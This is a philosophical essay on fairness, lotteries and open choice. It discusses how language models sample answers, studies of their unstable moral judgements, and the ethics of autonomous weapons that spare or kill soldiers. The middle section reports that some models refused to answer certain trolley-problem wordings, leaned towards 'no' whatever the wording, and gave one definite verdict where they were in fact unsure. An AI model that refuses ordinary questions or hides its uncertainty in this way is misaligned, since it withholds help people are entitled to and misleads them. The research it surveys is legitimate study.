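Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, partly agrees. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving the five and saving the one, but that the rescuer should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness.

*Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* (Lazenby, 2014) sets out the reasoning behind the first part. Each person has a claim to rescue, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Nobody can divide a rescue, so the rescuer gives each person a chance of it as a substitute. People with equal claims get equal chances, and people with stronger claims get better ones. Lazenby thinks Broome gives these chances too much weight. If one patient has a stronger claim to a kidney than another, a weighted lottery will sometimes give it to the patient with the weaker claim. Lazenby puts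 fair outcomes first and thinks the fairness of a lottery matters only when the possible outcomes are equally fair.

David Wasserman, another philosopher, denies that a losing ticket gives its holder anything. He thinks a lottery only expresses people's equal status. Lazenby answers with cases in which chances come one after another. Suppose Maria and Tess both need a drug, and on Monday the clinic can enter only one of them in a draw for it. It enters Maria, who loses. On Tuesday it can again enter only one, and most people would say that it is Tess's turn. That is hard to explain if Maria got nothing from Monday's draw.

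Broome's account gives some support to step 3, the claim that openness matters morally. The openness matters to the people the decision is about, because each of them is owed a chance. But a coin or a machine can give them that chance. A human rescuer who made an "open choice" might do worse, since he might be drawn to the swimmer who looked like his sister.

### Grinbaum's proposal

Grinbaum, who works at the French nuclear research centre at Saclay, wants machines to use chance for a different reason. In *Randomness*, a conversation published by the French telecoms company Orange, he considers a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. Its designers could let the public vote on whom it should spare, or give it a quantity to maximise. He objects that a moral conflict is more profound than a comparison such as "7 is more than 4", and that people don't consult a fixed ranking of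 values when they decide. He says that random choice would not undo the harm, but that it would have the effect of "removing the machine from the field of ethical judgement", and that good and bad would remain human concepts.

Grinbaum uses chance to stop the machine from making a moral decision, not to make its decision more like a person's. The designers still make a moral decision, because they choose which cases go to the lottery and with what odds. For example, they would follow Taurek if they gave one pedestrian and a group of five even odds, but not if they favoured the group by five to one. Grinbaum could accept this role for the designers, since he wants moral judgement to stay with people.

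Grinbaum's interviewer, Frédéric Serval, a data analysis manager at LEGO, objected that computers have no true randomness. Anyone who runs the same formula from the same starting number gets the same random-looking sequence. Grinbaum reports that the computer scientist Serge Abiteboul thinks the proposal could work only with irreducible randomness, such as a quantum device provides. Grinbaum thinks it is enough for users to believe the choice is random.

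If someone shuffles a pack of cards and leaves it face down, its order is already fixed. Drawing the top card is still as fair as tossing a coin, provided that nobody knows the order or arranged it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* distinguishes unpredictability from chance, and the draw needs only unpredictability. But it isn't enough for the players to believe that the draw is fair, because they would believe the same thing if the dealer had stacked the pack, and the loser would still have been cheated.

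Grinbaum illustrates the importance of trust with the biblical story of Joshua, who casts lots to find out who took forbidden plunder from Jericho. The lot falls on Achan, who protests that it could have fallen on Joshua. Joshua replies that lots will also divide the promised land among the tribes, and Achan confesses because he understands that the people's trust in the procedure is at stake. However, Achan was guilty, whereas a car's lottery would select an innocent pedestrian. Grinbaum admits that people often find random draws unfair, and mentions the system that allocates university places in France.

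### Too serious for dice

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, who discuss the robot Sonny, hold that a dilemma is too serious to settle by rolling dice, and that the way a person decides it reveals her fundamental attitude. This is convincing for Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. If he tossed a coin, his mother might reasonably wonder whether he cared about either.

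It is less convincing for Sophie. A coin would give each of her children the same chance and spare her from naming the one who dies, which hardly seems contemptuous of them. The seriousness of a decision doesn't rule out chance by itself either. In December 1969 the United States government drew birth dates at random to decide the order in which it would draft young men during the Vietnam War. An official who picked the men himself would not have shown them more respect.

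Whether the objection holds therefore depends on what the choice is for. A lottery is suitable when people have equal claims on someone else, but not when a man has to work out what he is prepared to stand by. That is why Chang forbids picking at random when options are on a par.

In both kinds of case, the coin's odds don't depend on the facts. If one of the five swimmers reached the shore, the odds would stay the same, and the rescuer would have to decide whether to keep using the coin. He can explain why he tossed it, but if it came up heads, nobody can give a reason why the one should have drowned and the five lived. A coin thus supplies an open outcome and perhaps fairness, but no decision. A language model also involves chance, but the facts in a question can change the odds of its answers.

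### From scores to an answer

A language model writes one piece of text at a time, each piece being a word or part of a word. For every possible next piece it calculates a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of piece *i*, *p*ᵢ is its probability, the sum in the denominator runs over all possible pieces, and *T* is a setting called temperature.

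Suppose a model must advise Sartre's student with one of two words, "stay", which scores 1.0, or "join", which scores 0.6. At temperature 1, exp(1.0) is about 2.72 and exp(0.6) about 1.82, so "stay" has a probability of 2.72 / 4.54, or about 60 per cent, and "join" has about 40 per cent. At temperature 0.2, dividing the scores by the temperature gives 5 and 3, and the split becomes about 88 to 12. As the temperature nears 0, the probability of "stay" nears 100 per cent. At temperature 10, the split is about 51 to 49, so the choice is almost a fair coin toss.

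The program then samples a word. At temperature 1, it draws a number between 0 and 1 and prints "stay" if the number is below 0.60. It adds the word to the text and repeats the process for the next one. Because chatbots often write out reasons before giving a verdict, an early draw can affect everything that follows. A model that happens to begin with the mother's loneliness may give "stay" a higher score by the time it reaches its advice.

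These odds resemble the weighted lotteries Broome describes. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, uses his theory to argue for adding randomness to algorithmic decision systems. But the model's scores come from its training on text, and nobody set them to measure the strength of the mother's claim. Whoever runs the model can also change 60 to 40 into 88 to 12 by adjusting the temperature, without learning anything more about her.

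Operators can set the temperature to zero, which by convention makes the program take the highest-scoring piece every time. In practice the answers can still vary. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the total. In the usual number format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair the computer adds first. A chatbot service processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the sums inside the model. If two pieces have almost the same score, the rounding can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer may then differ. The company may also have altered the model since the last time someone asked.

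### When only the wording changes

Whether this variation resembles a person's deliberation depends on what makes the answers change. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies on this question. The first compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models gave more altruistic answers than people did to the group problems, and favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did in the moral dilemmas.

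In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas without changing the choice. Most models leaned towards answering "no" however the question was put. If an employee asks whether she should report her employer, and then whether she should keep quiet, a model that answers "no" both times has given her opposite advice about the same act. People's answers changed somewhat with the wording, but did not lean towards "no" in this way. The models showed the same leaning in a third study, with 491 people and everyday conflicts taken from Reddit.

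The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the two biases. The version trained further to be a chatbot showed them. The version that had only learned to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. So the biases probably come from the training that companies use to make models behave well, although the companies did not intend this result.

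A leaning towards "no" can have several causes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses 20 dilemmas from the same materials to separate a model's stance on the act from the effects of an answer's position and the word that expresses it. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views do not hold up.

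In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether language models stay consistent within one moral theory. They asked GPT, Mistral and Llama models to reason as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists, translated the answers into logical statements and searched for contradictions. The highest contradiction rate they found was 78 per cent, among answers that were all supposed to follow the same theory.

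Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are less affected by how a question is worded. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on two well-known problems, collecting 100 answers to each version of each question. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. With some wordings, all four models nearly always chose to save the five, but with others, some models refused to answer or could not decide. The change in wording had less effect on the reasoning models.

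In the footbridge problem, the only way to stop the tram is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Reasoning models gave the utilitarian answer of pushing him in 43 to 71 per cent of runs on wordings that described the scene. Other models never did, except GPT-4o-mini on one neutral wording. An earlier study's wording made this difference look about ten times smaller, perhaps because it set off safety refusals. The paper recommends testing several wordings and recording the code OpenAI returns with each answer, which identifies the system that produced it.

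### The same words a hundred times

A reasoning model that pushes the man in about half its runs looks rather like a coin toss. On many other dilemmas, repeated runs almost always produce the same answer. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) tested four models at temperature 0.7 on choices between many people and few, young people and old, and people of higher and lower status. In 52.4 per cent of the 576 test conditions, the model made the same choice in all 100 runs.

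| Model | Conditions with the same choice in all 100 runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 52.8% |
| Mistral Large | 32.6% |

At that temperature, scores of 1.0 and 0.6 would give a split of about 64 to 36, and a hundred identical answers would be practically impossible. If a single draw settled the choice, the scores would have to differ by about 3.5 to give a one in two chance of a hundred identical answers. The program drew random numbers throughout, but they hardly ever made a difference. Choices between many and few produced identical answers most often, in 70.3 per cent of conditions, so the models behaved very differently from Taurek's coin in the kind of case he cared about.

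*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models' verdicts changed when a story was repeated and when it was altered. It used 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and nearly 30,000 altered versions. Its measure of variation over repeated runs is 0 if the verdict never changes and 1 if the verdicts are spread evenly. A 60 to 40 split between two verdicts would score 0.97. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.055. Altering a story was more likely to change a model's verdict if the verdict also varied between runs, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3.

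We would expect that correlation if the two answers had close scores in some stories, so that either a random draw or a small change in the text could change the answer. It doesn't show that the model had noticed that those stories were hard.

The answers are less uniform on rating scales. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put questions about healthcare decisions to 19 model configurations, ten times in each condition. The typical model gave its most common rating in 63 to 84 per cent of runs, depending on the question. The paper's chance level of 20 per cent for five-point scales is too low, because the most common of ten random ratings would make up about 38 per cent of them on average. The models were still well above that level.

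### Reasons, phrasing and the figures for people

An answer responds to reasons if it changes when the morally relevant facts change and stays the same when only the wording does. If a model advises the student to stay, but advises him to join when the prompt adds that his mother has moved in with her sister, it may be responding to a reason. If it switches because someone renamed the options, it is responding to phrasing. If its advice changes between two runs of the same text, neither the facts nor the wording can explain the change.

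Giving different answers on different runs does no harm in itself if either answer is permissible. But someone who asks only once can't tell whether she has received the advice the model gives 99 times in a hundred or the advice it gives once.

People's moral judgements vary too. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged the same 100 everyday dilemmas, and any two of them agreed on the better action in 65 to 69 per cent of cases. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, they scored between 0.32 and 0.36. They agreed much more closely, scoring 0.92, when asked only what would be best for the person described.

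These figures describe disagreement between people, which is different from one person giving two answers. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses a measure that doesn't distinguish the two. It runs a model once for each human judgement of a dilemma and compares the proportions that call the act acceptable. If 60 of 100 people accept the act and the model accepts it in 88 of 100 runs, the gap is 0.28. A model that accepted it in 60 runs would match people perfectly by this measure, even though each person might have been certain of her answer and the model gave both answers.

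A fairer comparison would put the same question to the same person many times, but she would remember her earlier answers, whereas a model can start each run afresh. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports how older people revised their answers to the trolley and footbridge problems after reading an opposing argument written by a language model. About 32 per cent reversed their answer to the trolley problem, and about 37 per cent did so for the footbridge problem. They may have been persuaded by a good reason, or they may have deferred to a machine. No group read counterarguments from a person, so the experiment doesn't show how much the source mattered.

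*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) grades models' explanations by the stages of moral reasoning that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed, and measures how consistent each model's grades are across six dilemmas, with 1 as the maximum. Every model scored above 0.90. The paper puts the typical human score well below 0.60 and takes this as a sign that people are sensitive to context, though they could also just be less careful. Still, if a model's explanations stayed at the same level while its verdicts changed with the wording, users would have little warning that the verdicts depend on the wording.

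Models also seldom express indecision. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people deciding which patient should receive a kidney were often undecided, but language models almost always picked a patient, even when the researchers offered them an undecided answer. Researchers sometimes override the hesitation that models do show. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally responded to dilemmas by saying that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers then told them to choose. A model that splits 60 to 40 over many runs therefore usually gives each user one definite verdict, which would have given her less information than the simple program that printed both of Sonny's options.

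Most of the models named in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and their successors may depend less on wording.

### Whether "deterministic" describes these systems

A language model that samples with computed random numbers can still be deterministic in the sense used for step 4, if its state includes the starting number and its input includes the other requests the computer was handling at the time. A user sees neither the starting number nor the other requests, so the outcome can be open for her, although on some dilemmas the model gives the same answer in all of a hundred runs.

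An objector who calls these systems deterministic therefore has to say where the system ends. A simpler question is whether the answer matters to the objection. Suppose engineers replaced the computed random numbers with numbers from a quantum device, which would add the same causal indeterminism as Anna's Geiger counter. Each of the chatbot's possible answers would be as probable as before, and no user could notice the change. Someone who thought it wrong to let a chatbot choose between Sophie's children would probably not withdraw the objection after learning about the quantum device. She also would not object much more strongly if the engineers set the temperature to zero and removed the rounding differences.

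A defender of the five-step argument can reply, as Kane would, that a choice must be both undetermined and controlled by the person's reasons. But even if this view survives the luck objection, the quantum device has supplied the indeterminism, so the chatbot falls short only in control by reasons. Its leaning towards "no" is good evidence that it lacks some of that control. A later model might keep its verdict through every rewording and change it when the facts gave it reason to, and it could do both at temperature zero.

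## The soldier who does not fire and the autonomous weapon

George Orwell fought against Franco's side in the Spanish Civil War and later described an enemy soldier he did not shoot. The man, who was probably taking a message to an officer, left his trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed at a hundred yards, but he also held his fire because of the trousers. He had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature.

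The American political philosopher Michael Walzer discusses this story and others like it in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In each, a soldier had the chance to kill an enemy who was bathing, smoking or enjoying the sun, but did not want to. The laws of war permitted the killing in every case but did not require it. They allow a soldier to kill even an enemy soldier who is asleep far behind the lines, unless the enemy has surrendered, is a prisoner or is too badly wounded to fight. Walzer thinks the refusals show that to say an enemy has a right to life is to recognise that his life is worth as much as one's own.

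Once someone has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. Shany and Shereshevsky give the example of a drone that circles over a battlefield, uses a program to identify targets and fires missiles at them. If its targets included enemy soldiers, it would presumably fire at the man with the trousers. He may have lived only because Orwell was free not to shoot, so his case is a good test of step 3, the claim that the openness of a choice matters morally.

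Critics of autonomous weapons give three reasons for thinking that something valuable is missing when a machine takes Orwell's place. They are most interesting if the machine obeys the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do, because if it killed more civilians than soldiers would, nobody would need an argument about dignity to reject it.

### The ability not to shoot

In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) points out that soldiers have often refused orders to fire. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks once it has identified a person who fits its target category. With some weapons, an operator approves each attack, and with others, an operator watches and can cancel one. If a weapon has no operator after launch, nobody can revise the decision to kill.

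Leveringhaus thinks rights are only part of morality, and he doesn't claim that the enemy soldier has a right to be spared. Killing an enemy is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, since many soldiers die simply because they were in the wrong place at the wrong time. Pity can therefore be a good reason not to shoot a man who would have no valid complaint about being targeted.

In an earlier article (2018), Leveringhaus wrote that robots lack "the ability to do otherwise". This need not imply that human choices are uncaused. Orwell's upbringing and the sight of the trousers might completely explain why he held his fire, and he might still have fired if the man had been carrying a grenade. Leveringhaus's argument requires that a soldier can respond to a reason for stopping, which a compatibilist can accept.

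A weapon that obeys the laws of war must also be able to stop, for example when its target surrenders. But it stops only for reasons that its designers anticipated, in the program or in its training. Orwell chose not to shoot a man who was holding up his trousers as he ran, though nobody had told him that this was a reason not to shoot. The simple drone cannot stop for a reason that nobody foresaw.

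### Death by algorithm

Leveringhaus's argument is mainly about the soldier, while Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, was more concerned with the target. He thought a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill, and that a human being should "decide afresh" each time. In his view, a person is no more than an object to the machine that selects them for attack. He thought the worst part of such a death was the loss of any hope of mercy, because the target has nobody to appeal to.

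The charge about objects is the weaker part of this argument. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, replies that soldiers attack threats, not objects. A soldier under fire has to treat the person shooting at him as a threat first, and the laws of war require him to stop when the threat ends. A machine that obeyed those laws would have to do the same. Zając adds that it could take more risks than a soldier to capture someone alive, because it would have no life to protect.

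Leveringhaus also rejects the argument from dignity, although he opposes the same weapons. He imagines a programmer, Tam, who decides that enemy combatants will die and sets a weapon to attack them. The weapon then selects which of three men it attacks. Leveringhaus compares the man it hits with someone killed by a mortar shell that an artillery crew fired towards his position. The crew didn't choose him either. If the shell doesn't violate his dignity, it is hard to see why the weapon's selection would.

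Peter Asaro, who helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, claims that human judgement is "constitutive of the system of justice" (quoted in Shany and Shereshevsky). He thinks that a process without human judgement isn't justice at all. Consent is constitutive of marriage in the same sense, since there is no marriage without it. Asaro would therefore not let a machine decide to kill, even if it distinguished soldiers from civilians more accurately than people do, but he would let it advise the person who decides.

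The comparison with a court is only partly convincing. A defendant can dispute the evidence and ask whether the rule should apply to him, whereas Orwell gave the running man no hearing and, at most, a few seconds of attention. That attention may still be worth having, but it is much less than due process, and soldiers under fire may be unable to give even a few seconds of it.

Asaro's argument also doesn't depend on step 4. He would object as much to a lethal machine with undetermined outputs as to a deterministic one, because neither exercises human judgement. Heyns's remark about hope is closer to the argument from openness, since someone who hopes for mercy must believe it might come.

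### The disappearance of choice

Shany and Shereshevsky sympathise with arguments from compassion, but they recognise that anger and hatred also lead soldiers to kill people they should have spared. They therefore don't rely on any particular emotion. A soldier may refuse to pull the trigger out of compassion, on principle, or on an impulse that nobody can explain, and they think the possibility of refusing matters in itself. They think that without a soldier who might refuse, neither side has reason to believe that another outcome is possible.

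They connect this with dignity through Joseph Raz's idea that people partly write their own life stories. On their view, a dignified life requires people to be able to choose and to see that those they deal with can choose too. This applies to Orwell, who could step out of his role as a soldier, and to the man on the trench, who could hope that someone would.

Their argument also has a legal side. The laws of war permit force against lawful targets but never require it, because they treat violence as a regrettable compromise. If weapons attacked every lawful target they found, armies would go from using some of the force the law permits to using all of it. They could then wage something close to total war without breaking the law.

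The claim about belief is the most doubtful part. An autonomous weapon is usually harder to predict than a simpler automatic one, and Leveringhaus says we might not know when, where or whom it will kill. A soldier who hears a drone overhead can reasonably think it may attack another target, miss him or run out of fuel. The outcome is open for him in the sense defined at the start, even if the weapon's program is deterministic.

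Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that this is the wrong kind of hope. Orwell's man had two chances of survival, Orwell's bad aim and Orwell's pity, and replacing Orwell with a machine removes only the second. That is a fair answer, but it changes the argument, which now requires that someone be able to spare the man and not just that the outcome be uncertain.

Suppose engineers gave the drone a quantum device that gave each target a one-in-ten chance of being spared. The outcome would be undetermined and every target could hope to be spared, but few people would think the device had restored anyone's dignity. Yet Shany and Shereshevsky say that a reprieve counts even when it comes from "sheer whim", and to the target a whim looks much like a random draw. They can reply that a whim at least belongs to a person, but then the value lies in human agency, as it does for Leveringhaus, and the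 openness of the outcome adds little.

Their argument is stronger as a claim about war as a whole. If any soldier may refuse, commanders can't be sure that their soldiers will carry out an order that is lawful but terrible. Zając grants that machines would remove this safeguard and would never refuse to fight because a war was unjust. This concern is serious, but he calls it a concern about consequences, which doesn't need the word "dignity".

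### Two ways the argument could fail

Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could override their argument. They claim only to have raised the standard that a defender of autonomous weapons must meet.

It is unclear how high the standard is. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, three philosophers who also object to autonomous weapons, suggest that a fall in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well meet it. Most people would probably agree. It is harder to say whether a fall to 9,000 would be enough, and none of these arguments provides a way to work it out.

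Leveringhaus also allows human agency to be given up to save lives. Many philosophers who base ethics on duties hold that no benefit to other people can justify violating someone's dignity. He explains that this prohibition doesn't apply to his argument, because he doesn't describe the loss of human agency as a violation of dignity. Shany and Shereshevsky do appeal to dignity and still allow this. They treat dignity as a requirement that gives way when respecting it would have extreme consequences, which makes it less absolute than dignity in German constitutional law.

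Shany and Shereshevsky also concede that their legal argument would be weaker if engineers built a weapon that imitated human restraint by sometimes holding its fire when the law allowed it to shoot. They are less sure that such a weapon would weaken their argument from choice, because its restraint would still follow a program. They see few signs that any state plans to build one. They warn that a machine trained to behave like soldiers might learn their fear and vengefulness along with their mercy.

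Whether programmed restraint would follow a script depends on how the program works. A rule against shooting men holding up their trousers would have saved Orwell's man but not a man in his bath. A program that had learned from thousands of examples might spare people in situations that none of its designers had imagined. The designers would then know little more about whom it would spare than Orwell's commander knew about Orwell. Its restraint might still mean less than Orwell's, because it might not understand what it was sparing, but that is a separate objection from the one about scripts.

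### Bombers, torpedoes and programmers

People have long killed strangers from a distance, which makes it harder to argue that autonomous weapons are uniquely bad. During the war in Kosovo in 1999, NATO pilots flew at 15,000 feet, bombed the coordinates they were given and never saw who was below. Leveringhaus doubts that they were thinking much about the value of human life. He concedes that bombers and artillery already make it hard to revise a decision to kill.

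He replies that the pilot still has to decide whether to press the button, whereas a weapon without an operator removes that last decision. He accepts that an operator's chance to intervene can be so small that it hardly matters, and says that we should then worry more about the older weapons. His argument is consistent, but anyone who accepts it may have to object to much of modern warfare.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller goes further in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), denying that an autonomous weapon decides anything. It carries out a rule that people gave it, such as to fire if a camera image matches one in a database with a probability above 95 per cent, and otherwise to keep searching. He therefore holds that whenever such a weapon kills, the people who chose its targets made the decision to kill.

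He also argues that attacking a class of targets without knowing which member will be hit is not new. Since the early 1960s, navies have used the Mark 46 torpedo, which a helicopter can drop after a sonar contact and which then seeks out any submarine in range. During the Cold War, a deep-water mine called CAPTOR listened for Soviet submarines and released a torpedo when one came close. Soldiers have long fired into areas where they only suspect the enemy is hiding. If human dignity requires someone to choose each target, all of these practices violate it.

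Heller makes a similar point about the victim. Someone killed by a missile fired over the horizon can't tell whether a person or a program aimed it. Even if he could, he might not prefer to be killed by a person. Heller cites Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests that it could be worse to be killed by someone who could take pity on you but won't.

If Heller is right about who decides, people still make an open choice, but they make it earlier, when the programmers write the rule and a commander launches the weapon. Either could refuse. But they choose without seeing the man on the trench, so they can spare a category of people, such as soldiers without weapons in their hands, but can't spare somebody because of something they notice about him. Heller's argument therefore answers the charge that nobody decides, but the man still loses the particular chance he had with Orwell.

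### Cruelty as well as mercy

Anyone who counts the lives that soldiers spare should also count the lives they take unlawfully. Heller cites the Early Warning Project, which listed twenty places where more than 1,000 civilians a year were being deliberately killed. He also reports one estimate that 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from mistaken identity. Compassion cannot prevent these deaths because the soldier doesn't know that he is shooting at a civilian.

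He argues that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it classified as a civilian, whatever its commander ordered. Soldiers who can disobey an order to massacre a village can also obey it. The safeguard would prevent some massacres, but a commander who wanted one might be able to change what the weapon counted as a civilian.

Mercy to enemy soldiers can also lead to deaths. In one of Walzer's stories, British soldiers at Anzio in Italy during the Second World War saw a German who was enjoying the spring weather so much that he hadn't noticed he was exposed. They discussed whether to kill him and decided to frighten him away. Their sergeant said they should have shot him, because he would now tell his friends exactly where their trenches were. Heller adds that the German might later have murdered prisoners, and that an army whose soldiers often refused to shoot would lose,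 even if it was defending its country against an invader.

These objections are strongest against someone who claims that human soldiers make war less deadly. They are weaker against Shany and Shereshevsky, who assume from the start that the machines may be more precise and think the loss of choice would matter anyway. For them, Heller's figures are relevant to how much might outweigh that loss. Heller thinks such arguments are impossible to refute, because people either accept the premises or don't. That seems too pessimistic, since we can still ask whether an argument's premises are consistent with each other, as with the claim that a whim can save a person's dignity but a random draw can't.

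### The reply to Heller

In a 2025 response to Heller, the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic deny that programming a weapon in advance is the same as deciding to kill somebody at the time. Heller accepts that nobody can know beforehand every target an autonomous weapon will attack. Schwarz and Renic ask whether enough human judgement is left in such an attack when the people responsible know so little about it.

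They think his older examples are too different to settle the matter. The torpedo and the mine targeted submarines, while the weapons that worry critics would use artificial intelligence to pick targets on much broader criteria. A soldier who fires into a wood where the enemy may be hiding doesn't know whom he will hit, but he understands what it means to kill a person. This is a good reply to the comparison with the soldier, but it works less well against the comparison with the mine, which understood nothing and could attack a submarine and its crew without anyone there to fire it.

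Their other main charge is that Heller compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. He describes at length how bias, fear and exhaustion distort human judgement, but some of his evidence about machines comes from the companies that sell them. To show that machines recognise objects as well as people do, he cites a Chinese firm's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 per cent accuracy, or about one mistake in every nineteen, under far easier conditions than a battlefield. He also cites a claim of nearly 95 per cent for a device that detects concealed weapons. Schwarz and Renic traced that claim to a promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls and hotels.

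They prefer to judge military systems by what they do in practice. The American military's Project Maven uses artificial intelligence to propose targets, and a person has to approve each one. One report they cite describes people who could approve up to 80 targets in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each target.

This example supports their case against Heller, but it also creates a problem for other critics. Shany and Shereshevsky think the difference between an autonomous weapon and a system that only advises a person is important for human dignity. Given 45 seconds and a set of coordinates, Orwell might never have seen the trousers. He could still have refused to approve the target, but he would have had little chance to find a reason to refuse. If openness matters because a soldier can respond to the person in front of him, keeping a human in the process isn't enough.

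Schwarz and Renic also say that critics don't have to believe that soldiers are good or humans have free will. They object that a machine can't understand vulnerability or the horror of a violent death. This objection avoids the difficulties about determinism, but it doesn't support step 4.

### Whether anyone has a right to mercy

Zając examines the arguments from dignity and concludes that only the argument from mercy is both sound and really about dignity. The others, he argues, are about breaking the laws of war or about consequences, or they demand that soldiers have certain thoughts when they kill. He rejects this demand because hardly any soldier in history has met it. In his view, an enemy can have a right to be treated in certain ways, but not a right to have the soldier think certain thoughts.

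Zając uses "mercy" to mean sparing an enemy whom one could rightly kill. He doubts that such acts do more good than harm, and gives an example of the harm from the end of the American Civil War. General Ulysses Grant saw a defeated Confederate army crowding across a bridge but did not bring up his artillery, because he could not bring himself to fire on fleeing men and hoped to capture them soon. Over the following week, the men he had spared fought his soldiers in some of the most desperate battles of the war.

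Grant at least knew the military situation and had the authority to put his troops at risk. An ordinary soldier usually lacks both. When he spares an enemy, he exposes his comrades to a danger that he can't estimate and they haven't accepted. Zając concludes that mercy by ordinary soldiers probably does harm on average if they are fighting for a good cause. If they aren't, he says, they shouldn't be fighting at all.

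That last step is too quick, because soldiers often do fight in unjust wars. When one of them spares a man who is defending his own country, the mercy doesn't have the drawback that Zając describes. On the usual view, at most one side in a war has a just cause, so there should be many soldiers whose mercy is worth having. Zając does accept that sparing people made sense in the First World War, which he regards as unjust on both sides. Many of the soldiers were conscripts, and sparing them could lead to an unofficial local truce.

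He makes another exception for child soldiers and for people an army has forced to fight by threatening to kill them or their families. But he thinks machines might treat them better than soldiers can. A commander with no troops in danger can order his machines to use non-lethal weapons or to try to capture the enemy. He also expects that armies would stop sending children and unwilling conscripts against such weapons, because such fighters would be of no military use.

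Leveringhaus can keep his argument even if Zając is right that nobody has a right to mercy, since he never claimed such a right. A gift can be valuable even if the recipient had no right to it. But if Zając is right, the man with the trousers could not accuse the drone's owners of wronging him merely because he was shown no mercy. This is a problem for anyone who defends step 3 by appealing to the dignity of the person decided about. It is less of a problem for those who appeal to the dignity of the decider, who may lose the chance to do more than his duty.

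### A dilemma or a permission

Orwell's situation was probably not a moral dilemma. The law permitted him either to shoot or not to, and two permissions can't conflict as two requirements can. Leveringhaus thinks that not shooting may be morally better in such cases, though not obligatory. If so, there is also no normative indeterminacy, since it is a fact that sparing the man was better but not required.

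The soldiers at Anzio came closer to a dilemma. If they owed it to their comrades to keep the position of the trenches secret, they were required to shoot. But a dilemma would also need a requirement not to shoot, and sympathy for a man in the sunshine is hardly a requirement. Most people would say either that the soldiers should have done their duty or that they were free to be kind.

A better candidate comes from Paul Scharre, an American who served in Afghanistan and later wrote about autonomous weapons. As Zając retells the episode, Scharre's small unit was watching a village when the Taliban used a child of about six as a spotter. The soldiers could either kill the child, or abandon their mission and risk an attack by a much larger force. They had a duty to protect one another and a duty not to kill a small child, and neither seems to cancel the other. They never treated killing the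 child as a real option.

Orwell's choice was therefore more open than that of Scharre's unit, although only the unit may have faced a dilemma. Orwell could have fired or held his fire, and no requirement obliged him to shoot. Scharre's unit faced two serious requirements, but anyone who knew the soldiers could have predicted what they would do. Like Winch, who found that he could not have condemned Billy Budd, they seem to have found that one option was closed to them, and their refusal was admirable partly because it was not in doubt.

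Scharre's case also shows how a machine could remove a dilemma without solving it. If an unmanned device had been watching the village, there would have been no unit to protect, and its commander could have accepted the mission's failure and ordered the device to leave the child alone. But if nobody had thought to give that order, the device might have attacked the child as it would any other spotter.

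Shany and Shereshevsky say that the choice to hold back belongs to the soldier and to others in the chain of command. A commander could therefore make that choice in advance by ordering that his weapons attack only tanks, or ignore soldiers who are running away. This would keep the law's permission to attack from becoming a requirement, but it would turn mercy into a general rule fixed before the particular case arises. Such a rule could protect far more people than Orwell ever spared, but the decision to spare them would not come from someone looking at them.

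### How often soldiers hold their fire

The argument from choice would be more persuasive if soldiers often spared people, but the evidence is poor. Heller writes that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law allows it. He bases this on a Vietnam War figure from a book chapter on military robots, but that figure is the share of soldiers who shot at the enemy, which is not the same thing. A soldier who shot at the enemy and later spared a man in a river would be among the 90 per cent. The other 10 per cent might have been merciful, but they might also have been terrified or had nobody to shoot at.

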